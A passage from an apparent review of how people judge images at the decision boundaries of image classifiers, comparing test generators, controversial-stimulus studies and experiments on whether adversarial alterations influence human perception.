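Truncation may have helped in at least two ways. It may have made boundary images less ambiguous, so that they looked more like their source class and less like the target. Or it may have improved starting images that were poor. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the effect, because the search rejected any image that differed much from its truncated starting point. In one printed example, the assessors rejected an untruncated digit that the classifier had labelled correctly, but accepted the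 truncated version, which the classifier got wrong.

The truncation study counts every accepted image as a fault in the classifier. By that count, truncation at ψ = 0.6 revealed 20 faults from 455 starting vectors, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation. But some accepted images may also pass as another digit, and the yes/no question doesn't distinguish these from clear examples of the source class that the classifier mislabeled.

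Scores for the same generator also vary partly because studies define label preservation differently. For SINVAD on MNIST, Riccio and Tonella report 58% label preservation among valid images, while Weißl and colleagues report 36% among all answers. Counting only answers that named a digit raises the 36% to 46%, close to the 49% that Maryam and colleagues found with a similar autoencoder and search.

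The same adjustment doesn't reconcile the results for DeepJanus on SVHN. Riccio and Tonella found 9% label preservation, while the figures from Weißl and colleagues give 42%. One possible reason is that Riccio and Tonella used only 5s, whose labels may be harder to preserve than those of other digits. The classifiers also differed.

### HyNeA and the question it leaves out

Weissl and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Mimicry, built the generator HyNeA. It adds a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network for each image until the classifier outputs the chosen wrong label. It also penalises pixel changes to keep the image close to the starting one.

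Each participant judged one of two batches of ImageNet images. Each batch had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, a diffusion-based generator from the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues. After people who failed an attention check were excluded, 11 responses remained for one batch and nine for the other. For each image, participants said whether the source class was present (yes, no or unsure) and rated the image's realism from 1 to 5.

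HyNeA scored 0.787 for label preservation, Mimicry 0.287 and GIFTbench 0.463. Weissl and colleagues almost certainly calculated these averages by counting each "unsure" answer as half a "yes". HyNeA's 20 images received 200 answers, so counting only "yes" answers could give 0.785 or 0.790, but not 0.787. With "unsure" counted as half, the score fits 155 "yes", 5 "unsure" and 40 "no" answers. The same rule reproduces the other two averages and all three published standard deviations.

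| Generator | Yes | Unsure | No | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 155 | 5 | 40 | 0.750 |
| Mimicry | 50 | 15 | 135 | 0.388 |
| GIFTbench | 17 | 3 | 20 | 0.438 |

HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large and statistically significant. It isn't surprising, because HyNeA changes its starting images much less. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, HyNeA's images scored between 0.74 and 0.78 against their starting images, and Mimicry's scored about 0.2. The GIFTbench result is much less certain because it comes from four pictures of pizzas and teddy bears.

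The question suits Weissl and colleagues, who were looking for clear errors by the classifier. But if the source is a hen, a "no" could mean that the person saw either a perfect ostrich or a brown smear.

HyNeA's yes-or-no question would have missed a large difference in Mimicry's earlier results. People named the source class in 46% of answers on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10. If everyone who named the source had answered "yes" to HyNeA's question and everyone else "no", the two datasets would have scored almost the same. But on MNIST, which produced Mimicry's best boundary images, most of the remaining answers named the target digit. On CIFAR-10, most of the remaining answers named an unrelated class or nothing, and people rarely saw the target.

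A "yes" answer can be similarly incomplete. A person who sees a creature halfway between a hen and an ostrich might answer "yes" because it looks enough like a hen, but couldn't mention the ostrich. Another might choose "unsure". Weissl and colleagues call the share of "unsure" answers the ambiguity score and suggest that a high score may mean the images make no sense to people, but it could equally mean that people see two sensible answers.

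Mimicry's low average realism rating makes it unlikely that most of the images behind its 135 "no" answers were convincing pictures of the target class. But a realism rating doesn't show what a person saw in an image, and some of the "no" answers could have come from the more realistic images.

Mimicry's 0.287 also can't be treated as a replication of the 19% source share in its own ImageNet study. To make the comparison fair to HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, which push the classifier firmly towards the target class rather than towards a tie between classes. They also cut the maximum number of classifier predictions per image from 15,000 to 2,700 and replaced two of the ten animal classes with teddy bear and pizza. Confirming that a named animal is present may also be easier than picking it from a list.

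Participants often disagreed about the same image. Weissl and colleagues report a Fleiss' κ of 0.336, where

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of pairs of people who gave an image the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected if people answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. If κ covers the presence question for all three generators together, the counts above imply that P is about 64% and Pₑ is about 45%. A separate κ for each generator would help show whether people disagreed mostly about Mimicry's mixed objects or also about HyNeA's more realistic ones.

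## Do people and networks divide images in the same place?

The studies of test generators mostly compare one generator with another. To compare people with a network, a study has to give both the same images and classes, then check where their answers differ. Vision scientists have run most of these experiments because they want to know how well a network models human sight.

### Setting two networks against each other

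Much of this work goes back to Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, who searched for images that two networks put in different classes. For networks A and B and classes a and b, they scored an image x by

c(x) = min{ p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x) }.

The score is high only if A detects a and rejects b while B does the opposite. Suppose A gives an image a probability of 0.95 for 7 and 0.10 for 3, and B gives it 0.20 for 7 and 0.85 for 3. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so the score is the smallest of them, 0.80. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because Golan and colleagues let each network detect several digits in an image or none.

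The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, so there is no original label that the changes could make wrong. Whatever people see in the final image, at least one network is wrong about it. This holds even if people see both a 3 and a 7, because each network has confidently rejected one of the two. DeepXplore's disagreements don't guarantee this, because its score doesn't require either network to reject the other's answer.

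For the MNIST experiment, Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. The participants rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, so they could report two digits or none. The experiment compared nine networks, most of them discriminative, meaning that they learn only to map images to labels. Pairs of discriminative networks often disagreed about images that were meaningless to people, even when one of the two had also been trained on non-digits. When one of the pair was a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, usually the one the generative classifier had detected.

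A generative classifier with a separate autoencoder for each digit predicted people's ratings best overall, but the discriminative networks did better on the ordinary MNIST digits. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 and 60 people, the best network combined generative and discriminative training. No network in either experiment predicted people's judgments as well as other people did.

If a network confidently calls an image a 7 but the image looks like static to people, the network has clearly failed. But such an image is little help in finding where people would draw the line between a 3 and a 7. Later studies therefore used generative models to search for images that people could classify.

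### Digits from the boundaries of small networks

Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on MNIST. At each step of removing noise, they adjusted the image to lower a loss, which they defined in two ways. Uncertainty guidance uses one network:

L = H(p₁(y|x), q₁(y)).

Here p₁ is the network's list of class probabilities, q₁ is the target list, and H is the cross-entropy, −Σ q₁ log p₁. For an image between 4 and 9, q₁ is ½ for each of those digits and 0 for the rest. The loss is at its minimum, 0.69, when the network gives 0.5 to each of the two digits, and rises to 1.20 when it gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other.

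Controversial guidance uses two networks and adds their losses:

L = H(p₁(y|x), q₁(y)) + H(p₂(y|x), q₂(y)).

Now q₁ puts all the probability on 4 and q₂ puts it all on 9, so the image has to make one network classify it as a 4 and the other as a 9.

The five networks ranged from a simple logistic regression, with 92.7% accuracy on MNIST, to CORnet-Z, a small network modelled on the visual cortex, with 98.9%. Each network contributed 2,000 uncertain images, for which it had to give each of its top two digits a probability above 0.4. Each of the ten pairs of networks contributed 1,000 controversial images, for which each network in the pair had to be more than 90% confident in its intended digit.

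Wei and colleagues also wanted the images to look like digits. In a separate experiment, they had people judge whether generated images were digits at all, then trained a small network to predict the share who said yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human judgements. They used this network to steer the diffusion model and to discard images that scored below 0.5.

Of the 400 people recruited for the main experiment, the 246 who passed an attention check were kept. The resulting dataset, variMNIST, has 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. Close to 80% of the images count as "success" or "bias", meaning that the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers. The rest count as failures.

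The 80% includes many images that people hardly disagreed about. Response entropy was near zero for about half the images, meaning nearly everyone gave the same answer for each one. If that answer was usually one of the intended digits, about half of all images count as bias and about 30% as success.

Careless clicks probably explain few of the successes. If people clicked a random digit by mistake 5% of the time, six people looking at a clear 4 would produce a false 4-or-9 success only about 3% of the time.

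The success rate was above 35% for the digit pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Controversial guidance also succeeded more often than uncertainty guidance, so images that two networks confidently classified as different digits were more likely to divide people than images for which one network gave both digits similar probabilities.

A network's uncertainty was a poor predictor of which images divided people. For VGG, one of the five networks, the rank correlation between its entropy and human response entropy was only 0.08. This is partly because the selection process kept images that left the network nearly tied between answers under one kind of guidance, and images it classified confidently under the other. The kind of guidance therefore largely determined a network's entropy on its own images, regardless of how people saw them.

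After Wei and colleagues trained VGG further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. The images evidently contain information about which of them will divide people, and VGG can learn to use it, although it had not learned to do so from MNIST's single labels.

An earlier version of the dataset contained 4,741 images, selected partly because people answered slowly and disagreed about them. Wei and colleagues found that networks matched 28% of human answers on these images before the extra training and 56% after it.

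*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, the related study of facial expressions, also reports that success and bias together cover nearly 80% of images, but the two studies' figures aren't equivalent. In the facial expression study, the intended emotions together needed only 60% of the answers, and participants chose from six options instead of ten. Its standard for success was stricter in another way, since each intended emotion needed more than 25% of the answers.

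### From duck to rabbit

Hu and colleagues measured where people and networks switch from one class to another. They converted the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" into lists of numbers with CLIP, a network that represents text and images in a shared space, and mixed the lists:

e(α) = (1 − α)·e_duck + α·e_rabbit.

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, then generated images from the mixture, using five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance scales, which control how closely the model follows the prompt. Ten random starts for each combination gave 300 images. No classifier influenced the generation, so the images don't target any network's weaknesses.

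The analysis covers 19 people, who saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices and found the value of α at which the curve crossed 50%.

They put the same images through eight ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has no general class for ducks or rabbits, so they averaged the probabilities for two kinds of duck, did the same for three kinds of rabbit or hare, and rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. To get answers like a person's, they simulated 19 observers per classifier, each of whom answered "rabbit" with the classifier's rescaled probability for rabbit. They then fitted curves to these answers as before.

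The table gives the average switching points for people and three of the classifiers. A lower number means the mixture needs less rabbit to get the answer "rabbit".

| Guidance scale | People | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.427 | 0.400 | 0.362 |
| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.419 | 0.418 |
| 15 | 0.485 | 0.445 | 0.436 | 0.464 |

At every guidance scale, all eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did. People's switching points were between 0.006 and 0.031 below the midpoint of the series, and the classifiers' were between 0.036 and 0.138 below it. Most classifiers also switched more sharply than people did.

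At a guidance scale of 7.5, ResNet-50 switches at 0.419 and people at 0.480. Between those points, ResNet-50 leans towards "rabbit" and people lean towards "duck". Where ResNet-50 is evenly split, most people's answers would be "duck" and roughly a fifth would be "rabbit", judging by the slope of the human curve.

The shift isn't due to the classifiers being generally unable to tell generated ducks from rabbits. Hu and colleagues also tested them on 120 images made from unmixed prompts. Seven classifiers labelled all 120 correctly, and AlexNet labelled 119 correctly.

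The size of the shift depends on the animals. In a series from elephant to rabbit, shown to 20 new participants, people's switching points were within 0.026 of the midpoint and the classifiers' were within 0.061. Most classifiers again leaned towards "rabbit", but AlexNet leaned towards "elephant".

The midpoint is halfway between two lists of numbers that CLIP computed from text, and the picture generated from it may not be half duck and half rabbit. Coming closer to the midpoint therefore doesn't make people more correct. The gap between people and classifiers is more meaningful, but it is a gap between averages over different pictures, so it doesn't show that any single picture looked like both animals.

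Rescaling the probabilities may also have moved the classifiers' boundaries. Suppose a classifier gives a strange hybrid an average probability of 0.03 for the rabbit classes and 0.01 for the duck classes, and puts nearly all the rest on "platypus". After rescaling, its probability for "rabbit" is 75%, even though it would label the image "platypus".

### Objects that divide robust networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied Golan's method to four large ImageNet classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. In this training, a network learns from adversarial images until small pixel changes are less likely to alter its answer. Such networks resemble human vision in some respects, and small changes designed to alter their answers can also sway people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether these networks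 also divide classes where people do.

They searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that takes 128 random numbers and a mixture of class names. For each image they assigned one class to each of two networks, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the inputs to lower

L = −log f₁(A|x) − log f₂(B|x),

where f₁(A|x) is the first network's probability for its assigned class and f₂(B|x) is the second network's for its own. This is the loss that Wei and colleagues used for controversial guidance, written out for targets with all the probability on one class. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one of them falls to 0.1, it rises to 2.41.

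Four of the eight classes were animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four were vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Reznik and colleagues ran the search at least eight times for each combination of network pair and ordered class pair, and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement from each combination, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image received ten answers. They chose between the two assigned classes and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

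On the images that targeted it, each network matched people's choices about half the time:

| Network | Matched people's choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time.

The four networks' average agreement with people's choices had to be 50%. The two networks behind an image give opposite answers, and people can choose only between those answers, so every choice matches one network and contradicts the other. But the design didn't force each network to be near 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation added, that network matched 85.5–87.9% of the choices. A network that divided classes as people do would therefore have stood out, and none of the four did.

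### The noise ceiling

When people disagree about an image, no single prediction can match all of them. A human noise ceiling estimates the best score a network could achieve given this disagreement. Golan and colleagues based their ceiling on how closely each person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's.

For two-way choices, Reznik and colleagues calculated both bounds by majority vote. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine people who saw the image. For the upper bound, they used all ten answers, including the one being predicted, and counted a tie as half right.

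| How ten people split | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9–1 | 90% | 90% |
| 6–4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5–5 | 0% | 50% |

The last row follows from the rule, though it looks odd. If you are one of five people who chose "lion", four of the other nine agree with you and five don't, so their majority always predicts your answer wrongly. The lower bound is therefore a cautious standard, and human disagreement can't explain why a network falls below it.

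The two bounds differ only for images that split people five to five. Over all 1,008 images, the bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%. The gap of 2.2 points implies that about 44 images divided people evenly. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Together, these figures imply that all ten people agreed on between a third and just over half of the images.

Human confusion can't explain the mismatch between people and the targeted networks. Even on the unanimous images, where ten people agreed on a class and one of the two networks preferred the other, the targeted networks matched people only 45.3–54.5% of the time. They matched 48.0–52.6% of the choices that people marked as certain, while the lower bounds were 92.6–93.5%.

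Networks can thus disagree about object-like images from a generative model even when people agree on the class. This weakens Kang and colleagues' argument for SINVAD, that a boundary search among realistic images should end in images that look like both classes. The result doesn't refute the argument, because BigGAN's images aren't all realistic, but it shows that a search can find a boundary people don't share among object-like images.

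The two-way choice probably makes people seem to agree more than they would if they named the images themselves. Everyone who sees a green lump will pick "tailed frog" over "garbage truck", although few might call it a frog unprompted. Reznik and colleagues call some of the images ambiguous or hard to describe. The confidence ratings help only partly, because a person can be certain that an image is more like a frog than a truck without being certain that it shows a frog.

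### Networks that the search did not target

The near-50% results apply to images chosen to expose the network under test. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on images made with the other three, the networks matched people 64.6–72.0% of the time. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images, and these matched people 60.7–73.2% of the time, averaging 67.3%.

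Much of the original mismatch was therefore specific to the targeted networks. A search that pushes a network towards a wrong answer finds that network's own peculiarities, which other networks may not share. But all 17 classifiers were still below the lower bound of 85.9%. On average, they agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other.

Among the 17 networks, those that resisted adversarial attacks better did not match people noticeably better. This fits how adversarial training works, since it keeps a network's answers stable for images close to the training photographs but does not directly constrain its answers for images further away, such as many of BigGAN's hybrids.

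### Why boundary images divide people in one study and not the other

Wei and colleagues conclude that people give varied answers to images from network boundaries, but Reznik and colleagues conclude that people mostly agree about images that divide networks. Half of variMNIST was generated with the same loss as the BigGAN images, so the choice of loss alone doesn't explain the difference.

| | Wei and colleagues | Reznik and colleagues |
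|---|---|---|
| Images | Digits from a diffusion model | Animals and vehicles from BigGAN |
| Networks | Five small MNIST classifiers | Four large robust ImageNet classifiers |
| Selection | Near-ties or confident disagreements that pass as digits | The three strongest disagreements from at least eight searches |
| Answers per image | About 6 | 10 |
| Choices | Ten digits | The two assigned classes |
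| Main measure | Do the answers go to the intended digits? | Do the answers match a given network? |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different measures. If everyone calls an image a 4 but one network calls it a 9, Wei and colleagues class it as bias and include it in their 80%. Reznik and colleagues would count the same image as a case where people unanimously disagree with a network.

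Wei and colleagues also report how often people chose the digit that controversial guidance had steered each network towards. They did so nearly 60% of the time for CORnet and VGG, about 30% for two other networks and about 20% for logistic regression. The average is roughly 40%, as expected if about 80% of the answers went to the two intended digits and each answer could match only one network. On this measure, the small digit classifiers did no better on average than the robust ImageNet classifiers, although CORnet and VGG were clearly closer to people than the rest.

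The choice of classes matters too. A 4 can turn into a 9 through a series of plausible digits, but no real object is halfway between a frog and a garbage truck. More than half of the class pairs in the BigGAN study combine an animal with a vehicle. People can often tell which of the two an image shows from a patch of fur or a wheel, even if the whole object makes little sense.

Photographs, like digits, can be ambiguous. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine broad ImageNet classes and found it easier to divide people with these than with digits. The pairs that worked best were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle, all animals. The similarity of the two classes may matter more than whether the images show digits or objects.

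The size of the mismatch depends partly on how the images are chosen. Hu and colleagues sampled their series at even steps, without consulting any classifier, and found that people and networks switched at points a few hundredths to about an eighth of the series apart. A search for the strongest disagreement instead finds images where a network's boundary is furthest from the human one. The two boundaries can be close in most places and far apart in a few, so a network can have a small average shift and still make confident errors on images that every person classifies the same way.

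## Adversarial images that also influence people

An adversarial image is supposed to change the network's answer without changing the class that people see. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether such images affect people, and most found some effect. Their results support three claims of very different strength: that people can guess which label a network gave, that an alteration makes them slightly more likely to choose the target class, and that the altered image looks like the target class. An image is semantically ambiguous only if a fair share of people see the target class in it, and the first two claims don't establish that.

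### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. The main experiments used 48 patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved until AlexNet confidently named an object in each. These patterns have edges and repeated shapes, unlike static. In the simplest task, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 pictures, such as "bagel" or "pinwheel" for a round golden blob. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%.

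Other versions were harder. One replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob. Two more offered all 48 labels at once, and in one of these, participants simply had to say what the picture showed. Zhou and Firestone also tested images of static, altered MNIST digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading surface textures.

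They mostly reported how many participants beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement from the same data. The table gives both figures, along with a standard correction for guessing,

(p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the average agreement and c is chance. The correction estimates how often people found the label without luck, if they otherwise guessed evenly among the options.

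| Task | Chance | Average agreement | Corrected for guessing | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 48% | 98% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 23% | 91% |
| Patterns: guess the label from 48 | 2% | 10% | 8% | 88% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 8% | 90% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 12.5% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
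| Altered digits: choose from nine digits | 11% | 16% | 5.5% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noise patch: two labels | 50% | 73% | 47% | 87% |
| Textured objects: two labels | 50% | 60% | 19% | 83% |

The last column looks much more impressive than the others because participants could beat chance with very few matches. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, two matches were enough, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would beat chance by this standard. The observed 88–90% is far higher, so the agreement is real, but none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on as many as half the pictures.

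The digit task is the clearest example of how people can guess the network's label without seeing the target class. Participants had to name a digit other than the original one, so someone who saw an obvious 4 with a few stray pixels had to pick the next best digit. Even perfect agreement with the network would therefore not have shown that the 4 looked like a 9.

Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, and they doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the pictures. Their results show that these images often contain features people can connect with the network's label, which is a weaker claim than the word "decipher" in their title suggests.

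### Changing the options and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. They tested this by offering participants four labels for each of ten patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. One picture, which the network labelled a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve, and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". An orange curve is enough to reject "penguin", but not to choose between a volcano and a lighter. The network was more than 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

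People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. For each of ten classes, a separate group of 100 people picked the most and least convincing of five evolved images. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing ones. Some difference was inevitable, since the images had been selected for how convincing people found them. But the network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not predict which images people would find convincing.

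Results were also mixed for images of static. People did better than chance on all eight of Zhou and Firestone's images, but when Dujmović and colleagues made new ones with a different method, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

They then chose 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. The competing labels made the test harsh because they drew on what 20 other people had said they saw. Still, the result shows that an image can have the same effect on many networks without looking like the target to people.

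The reply shows that people's guesses depend heavily on the alternatives they are given, but not that the guesses were random. Borji therefore included a "cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

### Images shown for a sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether alterations designed for networks change how people classify a photograph. They used three pairs of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. An attack on ten networks at once altered each photograph towards the other class in its pair, changing each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

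Thirty-eight people took part. They saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed a button to choose one of the two classes. The time limit made people less accurate even on unaltered photographs, so any small additional effect from altering the images was easier to detect.

Visible noise could cause errors just by making a photograph harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the adversarial noise upside down before adding it. The original noise fooled networks that were not used to design it 57–89% of the time, but the upside-down noise changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People also made more errors with the original noise than with the upside-down noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues,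 2023) reports that the difference in error rates was between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people saw an airplane altered towards "dog", this time by up to 40 levels, and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Lost detail alone wouldn't favour the target, so this is good evidence that the alterations carried some information about it. However, the effect was significant only for the faster answers.

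Elsayed and colleagues argue that their changes did not alter the images' true class, because people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a cat-or-dog test without a time limit. People usually chose the right animal, but they made more errors on the adversarial images (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes covered details needed to tell the animals apart.

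### Two brightness levels and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller alterations, without rushing people, by showing them two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, they could alter a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. People chose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Asking both questions about the same pair rules out the explanation that people preferred the sharper or less distorted version.

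The alterations were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and 389 people took part. Across all four sizes, they chose the version the networks favoured about 55–57% of the time (95% confidence interval). At 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

The participants were judging which of two pictures looked more like a cat, so neither picture had to look much like one. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed people one altered image at a time and asked them to classify it, they made relatively few errors, even when pixel values had been changed by up to 16 levels. The alterations influenced comparisons between pictures but seldom changed what people said a picture showed.

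### Why 53% does not make an image ambiguous

Suppose people choose the cat-directed version of the omelette 53% of the time. With about 1,100 independent answers, this differs significantly from 50% at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 answers, the probability of a deviation at least this large would be about two in a billion if people were choosing at random. Collecting more answers gives stronger evidence that the preference exists, but doesn't make the preference itself any larger.

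If people choose at random whenever the alteration doesn't affect them, it needs to affect only 6% of answers:

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53.

The other 94% could be coin tosses.

The table gives a rough estimate of how the same 53% preference, or a 57% preference, might affect people's answers when they classify a single image. A 53% preference means odds of 53 to 47, or 1.13. For the 53% case, the estimate assumes that the alteration multiplies the odds of a "cat" answer by this same factor.

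| "Cat" answers before the alteration | After a 53% lean | After a 57% lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 53% | 57% |

If one person in 100 would call the unaltered omelette a cat, the alteration barely changes that number. It noticeably affects only images that were ambiguous beforehand. Elsayed and colleagues show an example that they left out of their experiment, a photograph of a cat that already resembled a dog. In their judgement, an alteration of only 8 levels made it look more like a dog.

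High response entropy doesn't show that an image is ambiguous between two classes. A 53–47 split has an entropy of 0.997 bits, almost the maximum for two classes, even if the picture shows an airplane and the only options are "cat" and "dog".

The even splits in Hu and colleagues' duck–rabbit series are stronger evidence of ambiguity, because the same people answered mostly "duck" towards one end of the series and mostly "rabbit" towards the other. They could therefore use both classes consistently when the picture was clear enough.

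### When a small change turns a dog into a cat

Some alterations of similar size have a much stronger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared alterations designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with adversarially trained versions of it. They showed 119 people each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose from nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

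Gaziv and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of each alteration, measured with colour values from 0 to 1. Most of their results use a limit of 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 388. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, would alter each value by about 20 levels out of 255. That is between the 16 levels in Veerabadran's study and the 32 in Elsayed's. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random noise of this length doesn't stop people recognising the object.

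When the best hardened network was used only to push an image out of its original class, about 90% of human answers no longer named that class. When it was used to move the image towards a particular target class, 60% of answers named the target, compared with 11% expected by chance. Under the same limit, neither the ordinary network nor blending in a photograph of the target class produced a targeted effect.

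Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds and found little difference in how often people chose a class other than the original, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

If most people call an altered image of a dog a cat, the image is no longer adversarial in the usual sense, and a network that labels it a cat may be right. But the 60% is an average over images, so it doesn't show how many of them people disagreed about. People also couldn't answer that none of the nine classes fitted.

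Gaziv and colleagues also tried to make ambiguous images by moving photographs towards two classes at once, such as frog and bird. If this had worked perfectly, each class would have received about half the answers. They describe the results as imperfect but say that the network often combined recognisable features of both classes. An adversarial attack can thus produce semantically ambiguous images.

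Reznik and colleagues showed with BigGAN images that hardened networks are still not reliable substitutes for people. A hardened network can detect many features that make people see a cat and still misclassify unusual objects, especially those that another hardened network classifies differently.

Alterations made using hardened networks can also make an image's correct class easier for people to recognize. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) showed people animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and asked them to choose from 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on versions altered towards the correct class, with the length of the alterations limited to 20. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect. In one picture of an antelope, the alteration blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it, so some of the gain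 may come from removing distractions.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people classified images generated from ordinary and hardened networks. Their answers to images that strongly activated a class suggested that hardening greatly improves the match with human vision. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses brain scans from regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It mostly studies changes too small for people to notice, and describes their effect on actual brain responses as unknown. Even if brain activity did change, the person could still see the same class.

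### How many people have to see the target?

The share of people who see the target ranges from almost none to nearly everyone, so a study has to choose a threshold before it can call an image ambiguous. Gaziv and colleagues used a 10% probability of choosing the target to compare how efficiently different networks influence people. That threshold is sensible for detecting influence but too low to show that an image generally looks like the target.

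Suppose 60% of people call an altered dog a cat, 30% still call it a dog and 10% choose something else. Under the rule that Wei and colleagues used for digits, the image successfully divides people between the two intended classes. Under the 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues, it has not clearly changed class. A majority vote would label it a cat. These rules serve different purposes, but readers can't tell which one a paper applied if it reports only the number of "ambiguous" images.

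The threshold should also account for how people label the unaltered image. If 9% already call the original dog a cat, 10% doing so after the alteration is almost no evidence that the alteration had an effect. If nobody did before, the same 10% is a real change, although 90% still don't call it a cat.

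## How study design changes the result

The threshold for calling an image ambiguous, like many other design choices, can change a human study's conclusion even when the images and participants stay the same. The wording of the question comes first because it determines what participants can report seeing.

### One image, five questions

In a hypothetical example, 100 people view a small image partway between a 4 and a 9, with the gap at the top almost closed. Thirty see only a 4, 20 see only a 9, 30 think it could be either, and 20 see no digit. The table shows how they might answer five common questions. It assumes that forced guesses split evenly and that a third of the people who see both digits choose "cannot tell" when that option is available.

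| Question | Answers from the 100 people | What the answers hide |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this a 4?" | 60 yes, 40 no | Half of the "yes" answers come from people who also see a 9. Half of the "no" answers come from people who see nothing. |
| "Is this a 4 or a 9?" | 55 "4", 45 "9" | Nobody can answer "both" or "neither". |
| "Which digit is this?" | 47 "4", 37 "9", 16 other digits | Guesses look like real answers. |
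| "Which digit is this, or can't you tell?" | 40 "4", 30 "9", 30 "cannot tell" | "Cannot tell" mixes people who see two digits with people who see none. |
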